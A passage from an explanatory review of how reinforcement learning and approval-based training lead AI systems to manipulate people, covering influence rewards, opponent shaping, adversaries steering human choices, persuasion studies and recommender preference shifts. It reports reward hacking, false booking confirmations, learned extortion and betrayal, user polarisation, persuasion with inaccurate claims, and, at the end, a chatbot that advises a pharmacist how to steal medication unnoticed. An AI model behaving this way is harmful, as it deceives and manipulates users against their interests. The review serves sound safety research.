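A longer horizon also exposes harm only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compares training on single replies with training on whole conversations with a simulated user. For whole conversations, the reward was the average of a reward model's scores for each reply. The trained model still learned some of the same tricks, such as stacking several questions in one reply, because the reward model remained easy to game. In contrast, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports that multi-turn RL aimed at reducing deception cut it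 by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. In these two cases, what the reward measured probably mattered more than the number of turns.

### Whether training tries the behaviour

Even an incentive within the learner's horizon has no effect until training samples the behaviour. Suppose the booking assistant falsely confirms a booking in one of every thousand replies after a failed search. If training samples 16 replies to a prompt with a failed search, the chance of at least one false confirmation is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. With 64 samples, it is about 6%. Once a false confirmation earns a high rating, later batches contain more of them.

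Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied this process in 325 training runs on coding problems, where models could exploit loopholes instead of solving the task. They recorded when loopholes first appeared in at least half of a model's sampled attempts. Models that used loopholes more often before training didn't always reach that point sooner, and some that rarely used them at first learned to quickly. Models reached it sooner with more samples per problem, and also when the problems were ordered from easy to hard. Repeated runs of the same training recipe also differed. These models exploited code, not people, but if manipulation develops during training in the same way, one run without it is weak evidence that the next run won't produce it.

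Strategies that take several steps are harder to find. Suppose a recommender must show Bob conspiracy content three times in a row to increase its reward. If it tries such content on 1% of steps, independently each time, it will do so three times in a row about once in a million attempts. A language model starts with an advantage because its training text describes many strategies, so it may try a whole one at once.

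It is less clear how far RL can take a model beyond what it could already do. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that RL over many turns can extend a model's abilities, mainly by making it better at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors. The trained model's individual actions were not consistently better, and its advantage could shrink or reverse when it had fewer turns. An agent that manipulates someone over a long conversation would need both skills to keep a plan going and adjust when the person resists.

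Limited exploration can also make bad behaviour more likely. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed language models in simple grid environments designed to test safety, and found that they settled on locally rewarding strategies before discovering the safe policy. The paper attributes this to the models' initial competence, which let them find a rewarding strategy early and stop exploring. A chatbot that already knows how to flatter could similarly keep doing so if flattery earns good ratings before it learns to give better answers.

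## Can agents learn to steer other agents and people?

Researchers programmed Bob and the simulated news readers to change. Other experiments have tested whether a trained system can steer partners that make their own choices, including other learning agents, volunteers playing simple games, and people discussing politics. Several of these experiments rewarded the system directly for influence, which affects what the results can show.

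### Paying an agent for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents extra reward for having a causal effect on what other agents did. At each step, an agent k receives

r = αe + βc

where e is the ordinary reward from the game, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights. To calculate c, take another agent, j. Its policy gives a probability for each action it might take next, given what k has just done. Now replace k's action with the others it could have taken, and average j's probabilities over them, weighted by how likely k was to choose each one. The result is how j would behave if it took no account of k. The influence reward is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, added up over the other agents:

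c = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

Here aⱼ and aₖ are the two agents' actions, and sⱼ is the situation as j observes it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose agent A can signal or stay silent, and agent B can go left or right. B goes left with probability 0.9 if A signals and 0.1 if it doesn't, and A signals half the time. On average, then, B goes left with probability 0.5. When A signals, it earns

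0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. A also earns 0.37 for staying silent, because silence moves B just as far in the other direction. If B ignored A, A would earn nothing for either choice. An agent that signalled every time would also earn nothing, because B's average behaviour would then be the same as its response to the signal. The reward therefore favours an agent whose actions vary and whose partner responds to the variation, and it includes no term for whether going left is good for B.

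Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two five-agent games where each agent earns a point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't harvest while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. Everyone does better if all cooperate, but each agent gains in the short term by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others.

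In the first experiment, only some agents received the influence reward. One of these, in Cleanup, learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its neighbours could infer from its movement that there was an apple beyond their own field of view. In the second experiment, agents could also send one another symbols with no built-in meaning, and the influence reward went to the part of the network that chose the symbols. Both experiments calculated an agent's influence by looking inside the other agents' networks, which is unrealistic. In the third, each agent instead learned its own model of how the others would act and used that to estimate its influence.

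| Agents | Final group reward, Cleanup | Final group reward, Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from a model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat standard RL in both games. None beat the earlier method in both, though that method, unlike the influence reward, lets agents see one another's rewards.

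In the symbols experiment, the reward for influence helped the group, even though its formula ignores the group's interests, because the listeners learned to act from their own apple reward alone. A listener would change its action in response to a symbol only if doing so tended to earn it more apples, so the speaker had to send something useful to have any influence. The agents whom symbols influenced most also tended to earn more (the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest). In a separate test, an agent could let another out of a box or ignore it and eat apples. Standard agents never opened the box, but agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, because releasing a trapped agent greatly changes what it does next.

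Locking the box would also have had a large effect. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's actions may influence another agent in non-cooperative ways. They think symbols avoid this problem because a listener can ignore them, but they add that lying might benefit a speaker in one-off encounters, where it has no future influence to lose. With human listeners, even repeated encounters may not be enough to discourage lying, because the argument assumes that listeners quickly discover which messages were false. The family with no *Hamilton* tickets discovers this only on arriving at the theatre, long after rating the conversation.

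### Shaping how an opponent learns

An agent can also benefit from influencing others without receiving a bonus for it. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses actions for their effect on how another agent will learn, and its only reward is its ordinary score in the game.

Standard learners treat an opponent's policy as fixed while they work out how to improve their own. Jakob Foerster and co-authors dropped this assumption in 2018 with an algorithm called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness). Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first agent's expected reward when the two policies have parameters θ₁ and θ₂. A standard learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts it to increase

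V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change that the opponent's next training step will make to its policy. That change depends on how the first agent plays, so the first agent can gain by playing in a way that trains the opponent well.

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, played repeatedly by the same two agents. Defecting usually looks better against an opponent whose policy never changes in response, and two standard learners tend to end up defecting against each other. Two LOLA learners learn something like tit-for-tat, in which each cooperates as long as the other does. Retaliating lowers an agent's immediate reward, but it pushes the opponent's next update towards cooperation.

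The same ability can be used to exploit others. In 2022, Chris Lu and co-authors introduced a successor called M-FOS, whose outer learner treats a whole episode of the underlying game as a single step, so its horizon spans many of its opponent's updates. Against standard learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS discovered extortion, a strategy that makes it in the opponent's interest to cooperate but keeps most of the gains. When two M-FOS learners trained against each other, they reached outcomes that were good for both. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, a 2025 paper by Marta Emili Garcia Segura and co-authors, adapted the approach to language models. Their agents steered other learning agents towards exploitable play in competitive games and towards coordination in cooperative ones.

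These results are closer to what safety researchers worry about than the influence bonus is, because the agents were rewarded only for the game score. But the designers deliberately revealed the incentive to steer the opponent, either by building the opponent's learning into the algorithm or by making the outer learner's episodes long enough to include that learning. Population-based training unintentionally had a similar effect in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests.

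### Games with lies in them

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and co-authors published in 2023, consists of 134 text-based choose-your-own-adventure games. Agents can lie in these games, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no language. Language models labelled the scenes for behaviour such as deception, power-seeking and harm to others. Agents earn points for achievements in the story. The researchers found some tension between scoring well and behaving ethically, but they could steer agents towards less harmful choices while keeping them competent.

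In these games, the story's author decides whether a lie succeeds. The benchmark therefore measures how often an agent picks prewritten deceptive options, and provides little evidence of whether the agent could devise a lie that would fool a listener whose responses aren't scripted.

Social deduction games test that more directly. In *Among Us* and similar games, most players belong to one team but a few are secret impostors, and the group discusses the evidence and votes on whom to expel. Bidipta Sarkar and co-authors (2025) trained language models with multi-agent RL on a game modelled on *Among Us*. They rewarded messages for influencing the other agents, much as Jaques and colleagues had done with symbols, and their players won about twice as often as players trained with standard RL. The players learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence. Because the game requires some players to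 deceive and everyone to persuade, success shows that a model has these skills, but not whether it would use them where the rules forbid it.

### From a model of people to people

People are harder to train against than other agents because they get tired and cost more, and RL needs far more trials than any group of volunteers will sit through. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, got round this in three stages. They recorded people doing a simple task and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier ones. Then they used RL to train a second network, the adversary, to steer the first. Finally, they tested the trained adversary on new people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

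In the first task, people repeatedly choose one of two squares and see a smiley face if the choice earns a one-cent reward. Before each trial, the adversary decides whether each square will pay. It tries to make people prefer one square, the target. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't simply make the other one worthless.

The adversary trained on a model of 484 people's choices. When it was tested on 157 new people, they chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. Simulations show that it gave the target square several rewards early on, until the person had settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to pick it, so those rewards were used up without anyone seeing them. With people who tended to alternate, it placed a reward on the other square just after they had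 tried that square without success and were about to switch back.

These tactics were specific to people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, which then chose the target about 73% of the time. The same adversary's success rate was only 58% against the model of human choice, and the adversary trained on human data had a rate of only 55% against Q-learning. A system that can manipulate one kind of learner may therefore have little effect on another, which is a reason to be cautious about results from simulated users.

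The second task tested attention. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape, which appeared on 90% of 350 trials, and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose the order of the shapes. It spread the rare ones across the task but placed more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but the adversary could control only the order and received no information about how a particular person was doing.

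In the third task, a person plays ten rounds as an investor. Each round they receive 20 units of money and may send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever they send, and the trustee decides how much to return. The adversary plays the trustee. One version is rewarded for its own total earnings, and another for keeping the two players' earnings equal.

The first version, playing 209 people, repaid a lot in the early rounds and then cut repayments sharply, returning nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at the start, it sent back up to 75% to encourage them. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The fair version, playing 155 people, also repaid generously early on to increase investment, but later repaid in proportion. For example, if a person sent 10 units, the trustee received 30 and returned about a third, leaving both with 20.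 The gap between the players' earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayment.

The trust game matters most for understanding where manipulation comes from. In the square-choosing task, the adversary was rewarded for influence itself, since it earned reward each time the person chose the target. The selfish trustee was rewarded with money, and it learned to win people's trust and then betray it because that earned more. It accepted a loss in the early rounds for a larger gain later, as the recommender does with Bob, but here the strategy worked on real people. Still, the researchers had designed the game so that the trustee could earn money only through the investor's decisions.

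A model of people fitted to ordinary behaviour may predict badly once an adversary pushes them into unusual situations. Dezfouli and colleagues raise this problem, and their adversaries did somewhat worse against people than against the model (70% compared with 76% in the first task). The loss was modest, perhaps because the tasks offered so few choices. Others have since used the method. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses the square-choosing and trust tasks to probe language models instead of people. *Attractor Inversion* fits much smaller networks to behaviour in the square-choosing task, and reports that the adversary there mainly changes where people's preferences settle after unrewarded choices.

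### Learning influence from recordings

Dezfouli's adversary needed a simulated person to practise on. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) avoided this need by using offline RL, in which the learner works from a fixed set of recordings and never tries anything out during training. The recordings showed pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks gather ingredients, boil soup, plate it and deliver it.

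The players in the recordings mostly did whatever task came next and rarely tried to change what their partner was doing. An algorithm can still learn to influence a partner by combining parts of different games. Suppose that in one recording a player changes plans and puts a plate down on the counter, and in another a player notices a nearby plate, picks it up and serves the soup. The algorithm learns from the second recording that a plate near one's partner tends to lead to reward, and from the first how to put a plate there. It can then learn to leave a plate beside a partner so that the partner will serve the soup, though nobody in the recordings did this on purpose. Combining parts of games in this way risks overestimating the value of actions that the recordings don't contain, so the researchers used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of such actions.

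Hong and colleagues tested whether agents could learn to steer people, using tasks with altered scoring. In one, a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it, and in another it counted double if it contained only tomatoes. Someone playing by the usual rules, under which every soup counts the same, does badly under the new scoring, so the agent has to change what its partner does. They report that their agents learned to steer people towards better performance on these tasks. They also gave the agent a running estimate of its partner's strategy, so that it could aim for lasting changes. For instance, an agent rewarded for tomato soup might block the way to the onions until its partner gives up on them, after which it no longer needs to block.

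"Better performance" here means a higher score on the measure the agent was trained to raise. The plate on the counter helps a partner who shares that goal, but blocking the path of a partner who would rather make onion soup looks more like manipulation, even though the algorithm is the same in both cases.

This work weakens one reassurance from the previous section, that training can't reinforce a strategy the agent never tries. Offline RL can assemble a strategy from parts that different people supplied by accident. A company with years of user records might have many such parts, but a long conversation has many more possible moves than a small kitchen, and the *Overcooked* results don't show that the method would scale that far. Steering people also doesn't always require RL. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and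 colleagues (2026) had robots plan a few moves ahead to lead people into situations where their next action would reveal their goals.

### Optimising for political persuasion

Conversation gives a system far more ways to influence someone than simple games do, and the largest experiments on it concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models that the researchers had told to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking, and the researchers compared their final ratings with a control group's.

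They tried two ways of training for persuasion. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, here about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. It had no significant effect on persuasiveness. The second used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the other person. At each turn, the language model produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

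Neither method is reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 12 replies doesn't change the language model's weights, so the model never learns to produce persuasive replies more often. But the selection does optimise a learned measure of influence, and the same reward model could supply the reward for RL. The selection is probably best seen as a mild version of what RL would do with that reward.

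Even this mild version increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points among open-weight Llama models. It raised a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. On commercial models it added only about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter.

According to the argument in the first section, a model with information about its user can tailor a trick to that person. In these experiments, giving models such information added less than half a point. Politics may be a poor test of the argument, because the same facts about housing or immigration can persuade many different people, while flattery has to suit its target.

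Models persuaded people best by making many checkable claims. They were most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence, and across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Choosing replies with the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's later training accounts for that difference, but its methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training was responsible.

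The evidence suggests that lying did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Persuasiveness also had no positive link with the number of false claims once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The falsehoods look like a by-product of producing so many claims. This is only partly reassuring for developers, because a reward for persuasion that ignores accuracy does not train a model to check its facts.

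### Against expert human persuaders

A nine-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, fundraisers from a professional canvassing firm, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The best performers in these groups could win £1,000. The models were commercial ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which the researchers instructed to persuade by providing information but did not train.

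| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their average shift rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the AI in that round still led by 4.1 points.

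The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limit cut the AI's checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation, but it also changed other things, including how long people had to think between messages, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation.

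People could hardly tell which claims were true. How many of a persuader's claims were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This makes the result hard to classify. Giving people evidence is the usual example of honest persuasion, but if false evidence works as well as true evidence and arrives faster than anyone can check it, some of the effect may come from exploiting a weakness.

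The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. After talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

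Those are averages from a single conversation with a stranger, and people who talk to a chatbot every day might respond differently. The study also doesn't show how much more persuasive RL could make models if the reward came from real changes of opinion. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work, withholds most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models. Researchers have already trained persuasive models on simulated voters and buyers, as a later section describes.

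Both persuasion studies and Jaques and colleagues' experiments gave agents the goal of influencing others, so their results show that agents can do this, not that they tend to do it unasked. The selfish trustee and the *Overcooked* agent are better evidence of such a tendency, because they were trained to earn money and make soup and influenced people as a means to those ends. But their designers had picked tasks in which an agent could hardly do well any other way. A better test would give the learner an honest way to earn the same reward and record how often it chose to influence people instead.

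## Do recommender systems change what users want?

A recommender can get reward without manipulating anyone, by finding videos that a person already likes. People who say that recommenders manipulate users may mean any of three things. The first is that feeds affect people's attitudes, whatever the system was trained to do. The second is that ranking posts by engagement favours divisive material. The third is that an RL system has learned to change its users because doing so increases its reward. Field experiments support the first claim and, with some complications, the second. So far the evidence for the third comes from simulations.

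### Training a recommender by RL

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes the usual design of these systems. The state is a record of the user's recent behaviour, such as clicks on each category of article over the last hour, six hours and day. The action is the item or list of items that the system shows next. The reward is a click, a like or time spent watching. The discount factor sets how much future rewards count. At 0.99, a click ten steps away counts for about 90% as much as a click now.

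The state doesn't include the user's actual interests, but they lie on a causal path from action to reward, like the paths in Everitt and Hutter's diagrams. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that designers can't easily remove this path. A system that couldn't observe how people responded to its recommendations would have nothing to learn from.

Platforms have used RL for years. In 2019 Minmin Chen and co-authors at Google described a YouTube recommender that learned from records of past viewing and chose among millions of videos. The same year, Eugene Ie and co-authors tested a method on YouTube that estimates the long-term value of each video in a list. Facebook had already released its RL software, Horizon.

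More recent papers report large trials. *RecoMind* (2025) compared an RL policy with a greedy one, which considers only the next step, on 40 million users of a video platform. The RL policy increased the number of watch events by 8.85%. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes an RL system that the Chinese company Kuaishou used for 20% of its users. Over two months on its short-video feed, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The company considers even a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant because it represents so many people.

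Companies can also use ordinary prediction to reward long-term behaviour. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month trial at Pinterest, with about 12 million users per group, in which the ranking took account of whether people would come back to posts they had saved. Clicks on return visits rose by about 1% to 1.4%.

These rewards measure use, which is what the companies sell. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users, whose revenue depends heavily on how well the recommender maximises use of the app. Some engineers try to measure satisfaction separately. Because people may click on a video and then regret it, *MTRec* (2025) adds an estimate of satisfaction to the training signal. But its evidence of success on a live platform was a 7% rise in viewing time, which could also result from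 people finding it harder to stop.

### Simulated users who can be moved

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation in which they could observe users' preferences directly. Each user's taste and each item's content are represented as directions on a circle. Engagement is highest when the two directions match and negative when they are opposite. Users tend to pick items that match their taste, with some randomness.

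Simulated users' tastes also change. Each user expects future feeds to resemble the current one, and drifts towards tastes that such feeds would satisfy. All the users started near 130° on the circle. The researchers made users choose more consistently when their tastes lay in two other regions, at 80° and especially at 270°. Consistent users are easier to serve, so a recommender earns more from users whose tastes lie in those regions.

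With random recommendations, tastes stayed fairly spread out but drifted towards the nearer region. The RL recommender pushed them strongly towards the more profitable one. A myopic recommender had the same kind of effect, but a much weaker one, so some of the change didn't depend on planning ahead. The researchers then scored each recommender's choices in three ways:

| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Myopic recommender | RL recommender |
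|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The RL recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. Adding a penalty for shifting those tastes (discussed in a later section) reduced engagement to 5.28.

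Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender of political articles that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Showing this user a right-wing article multiplies their chance of clicking on later left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than one, though the chance can't exceed 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists don't react.

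A rough calculation shows why provoking people gets more clicks. Always showing left-wing articles to the strong-left user gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that the system starts with right-wing articles, and each one raises the chance of a left-wing click by a tenth of its current value. Seven of them raise that chance from 40% to the 75% limit and get 0.7 clicks themselves. Using the remaining 23 recommendations for left-wing articles then gets 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18.

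The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning on five types of user. It learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles to identify their type. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles to get clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they liked. The strategy also worked on types of user that weren't included in training.

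This strategy did not clearly earn more reward than a much cruder baseline, which recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this troubling because retraining kept producing the polarising policy even though other policies did about as well. But the baseline also polarises users by accident and gains reward from doing so, since about a third of its random recommendations to a partisan come from the opposing side.

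The main weakness of both simulations is that the researchers designed the users so that the recommender could change them and earn more reward by doing so. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which RL would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarisation effect on research in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's opinions, but field experiments have had mixed results, and some found that such exposure reduced polarisation. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended the political simulation to recommenders with a deliberate incentive to manipulate, and says the work isn't meant to prove that this is happening now or is even possible with current methods. Like the simulated news site in an earlier section, these experiments show that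 a learner can find a way to increase its reward by changing people if one exists, but they don't establish whether one exists with real users.

### Do feeds change real people?

The best evidence that a deployed feed changes attitudes comes from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the platform's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, so some had to switch feeds and others stayed on the one they already used. The table shows the effect of switching compared with staying, in percentage points.

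| Outcome | Chronological to algorithmic (1,206 people) | Algorithmic to chronological (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
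| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

Turning on the algorithm moved people a small distance, 0.12 standard deviations, in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. It had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party).

The last row may explain why switching the algorithm off did so little. People who joined the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and they would have kept seeing those activists' posts after switching back. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Following an account is a choice about what to see, so this is close to a change in what people want. But Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that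 people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study differ in some unmeasured way from those who hadn't.

This asymmetry also suggests a new explanation for an older null result. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. The users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. If the algorithm has most of its effect when people first use it, removing it later would change little. This is still a conjecture for Meta's platforms, because the study didn't switch the algorithm on for people who had been using the platforms without it.

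A more targeted experiment did affect hostility between parties. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. Participants used X as usual for three days. For the next week, the extension moved such posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

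People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals came close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the first). The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American public feeling. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but these effects were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. Most participants (74%) said they noticed no impact on their experience of X. The researchers chose the ranking in this experiment, so although it shows that a feed's content affects people's feelings, it doesn't show what content a learner would select.

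### Does engagement favour divisive posts?

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the first ten tweets in Twitter's engagement-ranked timeline with the first ten in chronological order. Elon Musk's account gained by far the most from the ranking. Several partisan commentators and accounts that post amusing videos were also among the biggest gainers. Reuters, the *New York Times*, CNN and the Associated Press were among the biggest losers.

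Gauthier and colleagues found a similar pattern in the feeds they collected. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one. Entertainment's share rose more, from 42% to 52%, while news organisations' share fell from 27% to 11%.

It is less certain that hostility itself attracts engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that people engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with moderate ones. Ranking by engagement could therefore spread hostility just by showing people more politics, since about a third of the political posts participants saw before the intervention were hostile. Changing the number of hostile posts also had no significant effect on how long people used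 X or how often they reposted or liked things.

The study behind that null result was far too small to settle whether a recommender can gain from making people hostile. A trial with 1,256 people would miss changes of a few hundredths of a percent, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users can detect and reward them, as Kuaishou did.

### What would show that a recommender had learned to change people?

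None of the field experiments tests the third claim. X's algorithm increased both engagement and conservative attitudes, but nobody has shown that the change in attitudes caused any of the increase in engagement, or that training favoured conservative posts for that reason. The owner's preferences could also have shaped the ranking.

A direct test would randomly assign users to two recommenders that differ only in how far ahead training counts reward. *RecoMind*'s trial came close to this, but it reported people's reactions to the recommendations, and people may watch more because the system predicts their existing tastes better or puts videos in a better order. To tell whether tastes had changed, the platform could occasionally show both groups the same randomly chosen videos before, during and after the trial. If the groups' choices among those videos diverged, the recommenders had affected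 their tastes differently. The platform would then need to check whether the long-horizon group had moved towards tastes that yield more reward. The test would also have to run long enough for such a change to appear. *RecoMind* optimises value within a single session, so its training wouldn't reinforce a strategy that takes weeks to increase reward.

Even a profitable shift in users' tastes could be a side effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a stricter criterion, under which a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations didn't affect preferences. Nobody can create that condition with real users, but a company could approximate it with Carroll and colleagues' method. They trained a neural network on records of what users saw and chose, and used it to predict how tastes would change under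 a new recommender. A company could train one recommender against such a model and another against a version in which recommendations don't affect tastes, then look at where their recommendations differ. If only the first showed people material they rarely clicked on, and real users' tastes then moved in the profitable direction, that would be strong evidence of learned manipulation.

The test would depend on how well the model predicted people. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the learned model ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised RL recommender. Judged by users' initial preferences, it scored that recommender at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. Real people are harder to predict than simulated users represented as points on a circle, and the platforms own the records needed to fit such a model.

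## What do chatbots learn from users' approval?

Outside researchers can study chatbots more easily than commercial recommenders because they can train a chatbot themselves. Williams and colleagues, whose booking assistant confirmed the failed *Hamilton* search, trained chatbots in four settings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, and used simulated users' approval ratings as the only reward.

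### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps.

1. The current model holds thousands of conversations with simulated users. Another language model had written about 128,000 opening situations for them, and no run used the same one twice.
2. A feedback model, told to put itself in the user's position, rates each reply from 1 to 10. The conversation's score is the average of these ratings.
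3. The best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations get a thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth get a thumbs-down. The rest are left out.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) changes the model so that replies from the thumbs-up conversations become more likely and replies from the thumbs-down ones less likely.

The updated model then holds the next round of conversations. KTO suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, which users of a product rarely provide. In early trials, a simpler method that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. This suggests the problem comes more from the ratings than from KTO.

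### What the model learned in each setting

In the therapy setting, users want to do something harmful, such as gambling, drinking or stealing, and give high ratings to replies that support them. The model learned to encourage them and to offer practical help. One user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of taking medication from her pharmacy to sell. The model praised the plan and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

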